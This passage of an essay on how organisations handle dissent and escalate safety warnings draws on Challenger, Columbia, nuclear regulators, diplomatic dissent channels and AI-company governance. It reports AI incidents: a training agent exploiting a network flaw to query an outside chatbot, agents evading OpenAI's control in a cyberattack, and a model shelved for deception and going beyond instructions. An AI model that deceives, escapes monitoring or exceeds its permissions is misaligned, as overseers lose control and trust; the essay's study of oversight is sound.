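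The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident traces the argument almost hour by hour. Thiokol answered to project managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. They answered to Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme, and he answered to Jesse Moore, the head of space flight. In the first telephone conference, at 5:45 p.m., Judson Lovingood, a deputy manager at Marshall, thought Thiokol was asking for a delay and suggested telling Aldrich. His boss, Stanley Reinartz, thought Thiokol was only raising questions. Reinartz later confirmed to a member of the Commission that he was the person who had decided not to escalate.

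A second conference began at 8:45. Robert Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, recommended not launching if the seals were colder than 53°F. Larry Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, objected that NASA had flown 24 times without a temperature limit for the joints, and that Thiokol was proposing one on the eve of a launch. He said they might not fly until April with such a limit. George Hardy, a senior Marshall engineer, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice.

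Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk among themselves and took thirty. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, went through the evidence again with a sketch and photographs of the soot, and stopped when they saw they weren't persuading anyone. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, then made the decision without the engineers. At about 11 p.m. Thiokol recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody on the call spoke up.

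Half an hour later Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the ships that would recover the boosters from the sea, but did not mention the seals. Mulloy testified that he considered the seals a matter for his own level, and that it had been resolved there. Aldrich, Moore, the launch director and the head of the Kennedy Space Center all told the Commission that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The launch director said he would not have launched if he had. Hindsight may have influenced his answer, which he gave a month after the disaster, but he would at least have had the choice.

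### Who had to prove what

During the call, someone asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he couldn't. Someone also pointed out that soot had got past a seal on a launch at 75°F. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Commission, observed that Boisjoly could never have proved the seals would fail, because most of them held even on the day of the disaster.

Thiokol normally had to convince Marshall that it was ready to fly. Lund testified that this was reversed that evening: "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." He did not notice until several days later. The evidence was too weak to prove the joint either safe or dangerous, so the side that had to prove its case was going to lose.

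The Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers changed their position at Marshall's urging, "to accommodate a major customer". *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, notes that this interpretation has dominated discussion of the accident. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued instead, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), that engineers and managers had together come to accept damaged seals as normal over several years, and that the managers broke no rules that night. If she is right, replacing Mulloy and Reinartz with more scrupulous people might not have changed much, but a standing rule requiring the contractor to show that a launch is safe under the forecast conditions might have.

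### Columbia and the missing photographs

Thiokol's engineers were able to make a formal recommendation, but seventeen years later the engineers who worried about the shuttle Columbia could not get the evidence they needed to make one.

On 16 January 2003, 81.7 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam about two feet long broke off Columbia's fuel tank and hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to a NASA teaching case (2013). Launch films showed the impact but not the damage. Engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Investigators counted three separate requests for images and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage, according to Spaceflight Now.

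CBS News reported that NASA withdrew one of the requests, and that a NASA official turned down an offer of help from an Air Force agency. On 22 January Linda Ham, who led the mission management team, asked who wanted the pictures. By her account, nobody said they did. Rodney Rocha, a senior structural engineer, did want them but apparently stayed silent. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* describes an earlier email in which Rocha asked whether the crew had been told to inspect the wing. He received no answer. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February, killing its crew of seven.

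Managers wanted to know whether the photographs were a mandatory requirement, but the engineers could hardly show that the damage was serious enough to require them without first seeing it. Taking photographs would have required little effort compared with what was at stake, so it needed far less evidence than sending up a rescue mission. Someone needed the right to order them without first proving that the damage was dangerous. The investigators later judged that a rescue by another shuttle would have been risky but perhaps possible if NASA had understood the damage within the first week.

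### NASA's technical authority

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003) found that NASA's existing safety staff "frequently accepted critical risks without qualitative or quantitative support". The board recommended a separate engineering authority that would set technical requirements and be the only body allowed to grant exceptions to them. It would have its own funding and no responsibility for schedules or costs. Before Challenger, by contrast, Mulloy placed a formal launch restriction on the boosters because of the damaged seals, then waived it himself for six flights in a row without Moore or Aldrich knowing.

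NASA set up a technical authority in 2005 and soon split it into separate lines for engineering, safety and health. Programme managers still ran their programmes, but the technical officials could refuse to approve an exception and take a disagreement as far as NASA's administrator.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety used this power to vote against the next shuttle launch because foam might again break off the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, listened to their objections and overruled them. They accepted his decision, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle flew safely, but one safe flight doesn't show whether Griffin was right. Unlike Moore in 1986, he knew who disagreed with him and why, but the technical authority did not stop the launch.

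It is hard to tell how much the reform achieved. BTW Media reports that an independent group judged NASA to have met 12 of the 15 recommendations due before the shuttle flew again, and that the first flight, in July 2005, still shed a large piece of foam. The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia, until 2011, without losing another crew. NASA had lost two shuttles in the 113 flights up to and including Columbia's last. At that rate, the chance of 22 flights without a loss would still have been about two in three. NASA had also redesigned the tank and begun inspecting the shuttles in orbit, so the technical authority would be only part of the reason for any improvement.

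### Who may escalate, and who may stop things at once

Reinartz could keep Thiokol's warning from Aldrich simply by judging that it wasn't a warning. The obvious remedy is to let any qualified person escalate a case without a manager's permission. The manager could add an opinion but could not hold the case back. If twenty reviewers each sent up one more case a day, and each case took half an hour to read, the investigators would need another ten hours a day. Since most of those cases would be harmless, the investigators might start skimming. But escalating a case commits the company only to a second look, and if a reviewer escalates too much, better feedback would help more than a manager's veto.

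Stopping an activity is more drastic, and the case for giving many people the right to do it depends on whether the stop is reversible. A paused test can restart the next day, but nobody can undo a police visit.

The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes an OpenAI system called Control Room that halts the output of research models within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no stop function. If monitoring software detects that a model in training has reached the internet, it also pages security staff and stops the work automatically.

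People can be much slower than that. On 20 September 2026 an agent in training found a flaw in its network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after about two and a half hours. OpenAI's August rule gives staff 30 minutes to rule out a serious alert before pausing, so either this alert did not count as serious enough or the rule was not yet working. Control Room, which OpenAI announced in November, may have made an order to stop easier to carry out, but somebody still has to give the order unless the automatic stop works.

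Stops also cause long delays. After the September incident, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes an earlier pause in some training after the Hugging Face intrusion. The monitoring that prompts such stops adds about 20% to the computing required, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). If any engineer could halt the company's main training run for eleven days, managers would soon look for ways to discourage them from doing so.

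A sensible compromise would let many people stop a test for a few hours but require a more senior person to approve a longer stop or a restart. The on-call staff who let the hacking test continue in June 2026 would then have needed less certainty to pause it. But if the stop expires unless someone renews it, people who want to continue the test can just wait. The test should therefore stay stopped until a named person restarts it.

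For users, the nearest equivalent is to suspend an account while somebody reviews it. A suspension can be reversed, but it alerts the user that somebody is watching and cuts off further evidence. A reviewer should be able to call the police alone only when waiting for a colleague could lead to a death.

### One person to escalate, two to close

The Challenger case suggests making it harder to close a warning than to pass it on. One qualified person could escalate a case, but two would have to agree to close it.

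We can estimate the extra work using the invented queue from earlier sections, in which software flags 90 dangerous accounts and about 100,000 harmless ones. Each reviewer keeps 80% of the dangerous accounts and 1% of the harmless ones. Under the new rule, a second reviewer must read every case the first one wants to close.

| Rule | Files read | Dangerous accounts kept | Harmless accounts kept |
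|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer may close | 100,000 | 72 | 1,000 |
| Two must agree, and they make unrelated mistakes | 199,000 | 86 | 1,990 |
| Two must agree, but the second catches only a fifth of the first one's misses | 199,000 | 76 | 1,990 |

The rule nearly doubles the amount of reading and the number of harmless people whose cases go further. If the two reviewers make unrelated mistakes, the company finds about 14 more dangerous people, each requiring roughly 7,000 extra readings, or 70 working days at 100 files a day. If the reviewers make mostly the same mistakes, each additional person found takes about 275 days, more than a working year. That may still be worth doing to prevent a murder, but only if finding the person usually does prevent it.

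Escalated cases move on immediately, so in principle only harmless files wait for a second reading. But if the company hires nobody, the same reviewers have twice as much to read. They can let the queue grow, which leaves dangerous accounts unread, or they can spend half as long on each file. If their mistakes were unrelated, two hurried readers would together catch more dangerous accounts than one careful reader only if each still caught more than about 55% of them.

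Trust and safety teams do not seem to have published results from such a rule, but breast screening is a comparison because in many countries two radiologists read each mammogram. Paul Taylor and Henry Potts reviewed the studies in 2008 and found that when a third reader or a discussion settled disagreements, pairs of radiologists found slightly more cancers than single readers and called back slightly fewer healthy women. The gain in detection was smaller than in the table's optimistic row, but it came without extra false alarms. A company could send a case to a third person when its two reviewers disagree. This would spare many harmless users a full investigation, but the third person could close a case that one qualified reviewer still thought dangerous.

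Requiring two people only for cases that someone has already escalated would take much less work. In the invented queue, it would add at most about 1,070 readings, or 1% more work. It would not recover the 18 dangerous accounts that reviewers dismiss at first sight, but it would protect warnings that somebody has already argued for, like Thiokol's.

Yet requiring two signatures might not have saved Challenger. Hardy had said he would not launch against Thiokol's advice, so in practice the warning could be set aside only if both Thiokol and Marshall agreed. Marshall pressed Thiokol, and Thiokol agreed. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the Tumbler Ridge account, so it would probably have been easy to find two who opposed a referral. The rule guards against one person's carelessness or haste. To guard against pressure, at least one of the two people closing a case must have a different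 boss, have read the original evidence and have nothing to gain from closing it.

### People with something to sell

Thiokol's managers were deciding whether to displease the customer that bought their rockets. At AI companies the conflict is usually between safety and the company's own sales or reputation. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, complained to Bond that only those who profit from the technology examine the companies' safety systems. The dispute over who turned down the Tumbler Ridge referral is partly about this conflict, though OpenAI denies that public relations played any role.

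Sales, policy and public relations staff may know something the investigators need, such as which hospital depends on a product that somebody wants to switch off, or whom to call at a foreign police force. Barring them from these decisions would be the simplest rule, but investigators could then lose that information. Investigators are also biased towards reporting, because they will be blamed if they miss a killer and will probably never meet an innocent user they reported. If they decide alone, there may be nobody to point out the harm a false alarm could do.

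A privacy specialist could argue for users harmed by false alarms. The public relations department is less suited to this because it mainly worries about the false alarms that reach the newspapers. Commercial staff could supply facts in writing without voting on the case. Lawyers should advise on what the company may legally disclose, but they are paid to worry about legal risk to the company, which is different from danger to the public.

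None of this makes anyone fully independent. Investigators often own shares in the company too, and a chief executive can overrule almost anybody. Boisjoly himself told the Commission that managers have the right to hear an engineer and then decide. But the company can at least require the executive who overrules the investigators to do so in person rather than through a department.

### When time runs out

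A dispute needs a default outcome in case nobody settles it in time. If NASA had required Thiokol and Marshall to agree by midnight or postpone the launch, Mulloy would have had no reason to stall, but just as much reason to press Thiokol to change its mind. Launching by default would have been worse, because he could have won by prolonging the discussion.

For an AI model, the default can be to pause. Anyone who drags out an investigation then has some power to delay a release, which is a reason to give investigators deadlines as well.

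The same default would be a mistake for referrals to the police. If every unresolved case were referred after 24 hours, an understaffed team would report more innocent people the further behind it fell. An overdue case should go to a named senior person on duty, including at weekends, and stay open until that person decides. Anthropic took nearly four days to notify the police about the user who had named its chief executive as a target. A published time limit would have given outsiders a standard for judging that delay.

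### Who decides about users

The companies' published rules are vaguest about cases involving users, where a mistake can send police to someone's home. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said publicly who signs a referral to police or who can refuse one, though OpenAI's investigators report to its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon. OpenAI's April 2026 description of its process does not mention a second reviewer for cases the first dismisses. The company aims to revoke access immediately after finding a serious enough violation, but it sets no comparable goal for how quickly it refers a case.

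Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its main published safety policy, deals with dangerous abilities in models and does not cover individual users.

### Who decides about models

Decisions about models follow more formal rules. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose policies define capability thresholds. These are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger protection.

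Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards but has no veto. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees those decisions. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, August 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework. It also covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

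OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, bars the release of a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. If the company accepts the risks, it must record its reasoning and the foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold. OpenAI also says it has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. This puts the burden of proof where Thiokol's engineers expected it to be. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, adds that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to use by employees, and another before public release. 日本時事新聞 reports that the advisory group "may" check these decisions, which is weaker than a requirement. Any employee can propose that the company disclose an incident, and the advisory group settles any disagreement, but this right to escalate covers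 only disclosure.

The rules are less developed for training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from repeated trial and feedback. OpenAI describes a full safety case, an argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable, as an aspiration. If a safety case were required, the people who wanted to continue a run would have to justify it, and a worried engineer would not have to prove that it would cause harm.

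The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy came closer to a two-person rule. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both had to approve the release of a model that might have reached a new threshold, and they had to share their decision with the board before going ahead. But the officer was still a company executive, and Anthropic has since revised the policy. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework required an internal governance body to find the safety case adequate before the company released a model that had reached one of the framework's thresholds, but it did not specify which body.

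### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what users had asked without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

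The decision shows that an internal test can stop a product at a company with strong commercial reasons to release it. Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had been launching models at "breakneck speed" and expected this one to be a major improvement, especially at working without human help. Cancelling it probably hurt the company, but less than it might have, because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra only a few weeks earlier and still had a strong model to sell.

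The cancellation is weaker evidence that a lone warning can get through. The tests were a planned step before release, and their results went to people who were waiting to make a decision. An engineer who notices something odd during a training run has no planned test to report and no one waiting for the result. OpenAI has not said publicly who made the decision, whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it or whether anyone argued for launching. It also confirmed the cancellation only after The Wall Street Journal reported it, so other models may have failed such tests, or narrowly passed them, without outsiders hearing about it.

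No one can say whether the warning was correct, because stopping the release removed the chance to see what would have happened otherwise, as Israel's mobilisation did in May 1973. GPT-6.1 Astra might have harmed its users, or it might have annoyed them by occasionally overstepping its instructions. Jain's team did not have to settle that before stopping the release, because the model had not met the company's required standard.

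## How staff can disagree and be heard

An employee who has lost the argument and still thinks the decision is wrong needs a dissent channel, because rules about who decides do not help them. American government agencies have run such channels for half a century, though most of the messages sent through them remain secret.

A dissent channel's usefulness depends on who may use it, who has to read the message, who has to answer and by when, what protects the author, and whether the disputed action stops in the meantime. The table compares the US State Department's Dissent Channel, for staff who disagree with foreign policy, with two procedures at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants. NRC staff use non-concurrence to object to a draft document, and a differing professional opinion to object to a position the agency has adopted.

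| | Dissent Channel | Differing professional opinion | Non-concurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Employees who are US citizens, but not contractors | Employees and contractors, though only employees may appeal | Employees who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the draft |
| Who must read it | The secretary of state and four other officials | A panel of experts not involved in the issue, then a senior manager | A senior manager above the person who signs the document |
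| Who answers, and when | The policy planning staff, normally in 30 to 60 working days | The senior manager, with a goal of 135 business days | The senior manager, in about 59 business days |
| What protects the author | Confidentiality and a ban on reprisals | A ban on reprisals, and a manager can submit it for someone who wants to stay unnamed | A ban on reprisals |
| Does action pause? | No rule requires it | Not automatically, but officials can act at once on an urgent safety issue | Usually, because managers deal with the objection before issuing the document |

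The first column follows the State Department's *2 FAM 070 Dissent Channel* (1998), which the department may have changed since. The other columns follow NRC directives on differing professional opinions (2023) and non-concurrence (2020). The 59-day figure comes from Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), which describes a recent reform of both procedures.

### The Kabul cable

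The State Department's Dissent Channel grew out of the Vietnam War. Berndt and Holzer recount in *The State Department Dissent Channel* that more than 50 diplomats signed a letter in 1970 opposing the invasion of Cambodia. The letter leaked, and President Nixon called a senior official in the middle of the night to demand that the department fire them. The department did not fire them, and in 1971 it established a right to dissent. Between 1972 and 2017, staff sent an average of almost nine messages a year through the channel.

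On 13 July 2021, about two dozen diplomats at the embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, that the city might fall soon after American troops left. According to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in the Gazette's *US diplomats sent memo urging swift evacuation of Afghan allies*, they wanted the department to start collecting details of Afghans who qualified for special visas and to begin evacuation flights by 1 August. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August.

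Under the 1998 rules, the department could have taken 30 working days to reply, until 24 August, nine days after the city fell. A spokesperson told the journalist Jonathan Guyer, writing for The American Prospect, that the department had quickly worked the cable's ideas into its contingency planning. But three anonymous sources told Guyer that Jake Sullivan, the president's national security adviser, learned of the cable only when the Journal reported it a month later. Sullivan's staff were coordinating the withdrawal across the government. The department answered that it keeps such messages "strictly between the Department's leadership and the authors". This confidentiality protects dissenters, but in July 2021 it seems to have kept a warning from the officials who could have ordered other departments to act on it.

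An office outside the normal chain of command has less reason to defend the existing policy, but it may also know less about the subject. Salman Ahmed ran the policy planning staff, which manages the channel and drafts the replies. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Interview of Salman Ahmed* (2024), he said that his office had no officer dedicated to Afghanistan at the time and had played little part in Afghan policy until the cable arrived. The cable did prompt his staff to start working out what a Taliban takeover would mean for American law, diplomacy and counterterrorism. After the withdrawal, he began chairing meetings of senior officials to look 6 to 18 months ahead for unlikely events that would do great damage.

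The cable's text is still classified, so outsiders cannot judge how much else it changed. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman McCaul Reads Afghanistan Dissent Channel Cable and State Response* records that the committee's chairman eventually read the cable but could not discuss its contents. He cited three former ambassadors who thought letting Congress see such cables would not deter dissenters.

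Secrecy can also protect the leadership. In The Foreign Service Journal (2026), a winner of a 2025 award for dissent says the secretary of state publicly denied that her group's winning cable existed. Berndt and Holzer argue that dissent messages often prompt policy reviews or change timetables. They may be right, but Holzer used to oversee the channel, and the recent examples are classified.

### What nuclear regulators think of their channels

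The NRC makes thousands of decisions, but its staff use their two procedures about ten times a year or less, according to Nuclear News. An informal conversation may usually be enough, as the NRC (2014) says it is in the vast majority of cases, or staff may be afraid to use the procedures. Because either explanation is possible, Harrison (2018) concluded in an internal NRC review, *Differing Views Program Improvement Project*, that a rise or fall in use does not measure how well the procedures work.

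Staff surveys suggest that both explanations are partly true. *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment* (Lochbaum, 2018) reports that 77% of staff in 2015 thought it was safe to speak up. But only 64% thought people could take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal, and 20% had heard of a colleague who had met a negative reaction in the past year. Lochbaum was writing for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear safety. *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, from the same group, reports that only 15% of staff were willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion, and that 53% said their co-workers would not use non-concurrence. These figures may be compatible with the 77%, because someone can feel safe talking to a manager and still not want to file a formal objection.

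Staff who have submitted a differing professional opinion are best placed to judge the process, but there are very few of them. In a 2016 survey, 100% of the submitters who responded said they had suffered a negative consequence, though Lochbaum points out that this could have been a single person.

The evidence that the two procedures are slow is stronger. Harrison collected more than 400 concerns about them. The NRC's tracking data confirmed the concerns about delay, but the agency had no data to check the others. The goal of 135 business days is more than six months, and an appeal can add another 77.

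In March 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) cut its target times for reviewing differing professional opinions to 11 to 21 business days, and for non-concurrences to 11 to 15. Staff now rank each concern by its importance to safety and check whether the agency has already answered it. Reviewers work on nothing else until they finish. In two trials, non-concurrences took an average of 7.5 business days. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, says the reviews will be as thorough as before.

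Two trials can't establish that. Congress and the White House wanted faster licensing, and whoever ranks a concern as unimportant now has more power to dispose of it quickly. But giving reviewers time to concentrate on one case should make their work faster and better, and an AI company could easily copy that practice.

### Israel's professional doubters

After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a devil's advocate unit, nicknamed Ipcha Mistabra, an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". Yosef Kuperwasser, a former head of the research division, describes the unit in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Its experienced officers criticise the analysts' papers and write their own, arguing for different conclusions. They send their papers directly to the director of military intelligence and the country's main decision-makers,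 so the analysts cannot block them.

The unit still existed in 2023, but nothing it wrote prevented the surprise of 7 October. One possible reason is that readers know its officers have to disagree. When the unit warns of war, a general can assume it would have done so anyway. Wars are also rare, so a unit that always argues against the prevailing view will usually be wrong, and ignoring it will usually look sensible.

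*Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, compared groups that faced a sincere dissenter with groups that faced a devil's advocate who had been assigned a position to argue. Some of the groups with a devil's advocate knew that the advocate privately agreed with the position, some knew that the advocate disagreed, and some did not know what the advocate thought. The groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than any of the others. It made little difference whether the devil's advocate believed the argument, so the assigned role itself seems to have been the problem.

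*Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (Nemeth and colleagues, 2001) found that a devil's advocate could lead people to think of more arguments for the view they already held. They may have felt that they had considered the other side and could stop.

These were short laboratory discussions in which nobody's career or safety was at stake, and they measured the ideas people produced, not whether real groups reach the right decision. But Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey found something similar in 2002 with about 200 employees and managers. Groups whose members really disagreed were less inclined to look only for information that supported their first choice. A devil's advocate helped too, but less. Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments also found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with unchallenged expert advice. A devil's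 advocate is therefore probably better than no critic, but worse than a colleague who really disagrees.

Sincere dissenters can fail too. An analyst in Israel's Unit 8200 dissented in July 2023, as did some of the OpenAI employees who discussed the Tumbler Ridge account. Since both organisations already had people offering the opposing view, they needed a rule for what happens after someone with authority rejects it, rather than a devil's advocate.

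### Why people say nothing

A channel for raising concerns only helps if employees use it. Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from several industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003). Eighty-five percent recalled at least one time when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Many feared that colleagues would see them as troublemakers or that speaking up would damage a relationship. Others expected it to make no difference.

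Employees may also censor themselves even if they have had no bad experience at their current company. In *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011), James Detert and Amy Edmondson found that people carry unspoken rules from one job to another, such as never going over the boss's head or raising a problem without solid data or a solution. The rule about solid data is especially harmful for warnings, because early evidence of danger is usually weak.

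People sometimes stay silent even when the danger is immediate. Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote surveyed 1,751 crew members at a European airline for *Silence That May Kill* (2012). The crew members reported speaking up in only about half of the situations where they thought they should. Airlines have for decades trained crews to challenge each other, so an AI company shouldn't expect an open-door policy to do much better.

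These reasons for silence need different remedies. Anonymity helps someone who fears punishment, but not someone who thinks nobody will listen. That person needs evidence that earlier dissenters received a proper answer and sometimes won. The NRC publishes some completed cases at the dissenter's request, so other staff can check how those cases were handled.

### Channels inside AI companies

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice and released former employees from most of these promises. In June thirteen people, eleven of whom were working or had worked at OpenAI, published an open letter called *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate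 because these mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the dangers of AI were not illegal. They asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks;
- create an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- support open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- refrain from punishing employees who go public after other routes have failed.

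Companies have since adopted parts of this. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns and set up a hotline that employees can use anonymously. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, found that only OpenAI, out of seven leading developers, had published its full whistleblowing policy. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's scaling policy let staff anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, and promised a route to the board for complaints about the officer.

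Anthropic's channel covered the company's rules for dangerous models. A reviewer who thinks a manager misjudged a threatening conversation may not be alleging a breach of any rule, because the manager may have followed the company's rules and still made the wrong decision. A whistleblowing policy designed for misconduct handles such a case badly, because investigators can find no misconduct and close the complaint without reconsidering whether the user is dangerous.

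### California's SB 53 and one violent user

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, protects employees who report certain dangers to the state attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with the power to investigate. It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Its definition excludes contractors, whereas the Nuclear Regulatory Commission allows them to submit a differing professional opinion.

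A developer of frontier models with annual revenue above $500 million must also provide an internal channel that these employees can use anonymously. Each month, the company must tell the person who made a report how the investigation is going and what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any officer or director accused in a report. These provisions do not require the company to pause the reported activity.

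To qualify, the danger must come from a "catastrophic risk". This means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
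- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A flag about one violent user would almost certainly fall outside this definition. Van Rootselaar killed eight other people and wounded about 25, a total of roughly 33 victims even if every injury was serious. Even a shooting with 60 victims would probably not qualify, because a person would carry it out with an ordinary gun. The reviewer also might not be a protected employee, since reading threatening conversations isn't clearly the same job as managing critical safety incidents.

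California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, also protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. But a company that decides not to call the police about a user may not have broken any law, so an employee who reports that decision may not be protected. The *Right to Warn* letter criticized this gap.

SB 53 fits the Hugging Face warnings better, because the agents evaded OpenAI's control and later carried out a cyberattack. But an engineer who objected on 27 June 2026 would have had to argue, with a message board and a network scan as evidence, that the foreseeable result was more than 50 casualties or a billion dollars of damage. The engineer might have found it easier to allege that OpenAI was violating SB 53, for instance by not following its published safety framework, because the law protects such reports even when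 there is no catastrophic risk.

### Europe and Congress

From 2 August 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower directive also covers breaches of its AI Act. The directive protects contractors as well as employees. Companies with at least 50 workers must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback to the person who made it within three months. Since November 2025, people have been able to write anonymously to the European AI Office, which supervises the largest models.

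Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" includes a single death that an AI system leads to directly or indirectly. An employee who reported that a chatbot had coached a killer might therefore have a case in Europe where one in California would not. But the act does not require companies to report dangerous users to the police, so a reviewer who wants a user reported before anyone dies would struggle to identify a breach.

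A bill in the US Congress, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would suit that reviewer better. As Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, it would protect people who report a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that the use of AI may pose to public safety, and it sets no minimum number of victims. Had it been law, an employee who thought the company had mishandled the Tumbler Ridge account could plausibly have relied on it. But the bill mainly gives employees a remedy after the company retaliates, and getting a job back two years later would not change how the company handled the warning.

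### What resignation achieves and costs

Staff who have tried the internal routes can still resign. The State Department tells applicants that they must publicly defend American policy whatever their private reservations, and that those who can't may have to consider resigning.

The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged current models to be low-risk. This was his personal estimate, not the company's. It suggests that Coxon's fear was not unusual inside Anthropic, and that two people can share much of it and disagree about whether to stay.

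By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026). The company had recently shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which supports the claim that it sometimes slows down, but one cancelled release doesn't answer a complaint about culture, and outsiders have little evidence to judge either side.

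Resigning attracts attention that an internal memo can't, and giving up a salary and perhaps shares makes the dissenter more credible. But the company loses someone who was willing to object, as the economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The people who care most about an organisation's failings are often its best critics and the first to leave, so those who remain may put up less resistance. Dissenters can use the threat of resigning to help win an argument, but they lose that leverage once they resign.

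A former employee also cannot see new evidence. Someone who left OpenAI in May 2026 would not have known about the alert on 27 June. Public resignations are a biased sample of opinion, because people who think a company's precautions are adequate rarely resign to say so. Resignations show that some well-informed people are alarmed, but not how many of their colleagues examined the same evidence without becoming alarmed.

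Resigning is nearly useless in a case about one user. The employee could not properly publish the private conversation, which leaves only a general complaint about the company's decisions. By the time anyone investigated that complaint, the danger might have passed or the attack might have happened.

### When the answer has to come today

A slow channel can be fast enough in some cases. If somebody had reported the Tumbler Ridge decision at the end of June 2025 through a channel like the one SB 53 now requires, OpenAI's directors should have seen the report by about the end of September, more than four months before the shooting. The same channel would have been far too slow in the case of the Florida woman who threatened a sheriff's office and wrote about a new gun the next day. It would probably also have been too slow for the Hugging Face warnings, because the agents' intrusion began two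 weeks after the on-call staff let the test continue. Even the NRC's new minimum of 11 business days would have ended after that.

English hospitals have built a faster kind of channel. Martha Mills, aged 13, died of sepsis in 2021 after doctors did not act on her parents' fears that she was getting worse. Under Martha's Rule, patients, relatives and staff at participating hospitals can now call at any hour for an urgent review by a different clinical team. NHS England counted nearly 5,000 calls between September 2024 and June 2025, and about 240 of them, or one in twenty, led to interventions that may have saved a life. Nobody knows how many of those patients would have received the same treatment without a call. Most callers were not reporting an emergency of that kind, but a wrong call usually took up only some of a medical team's time.

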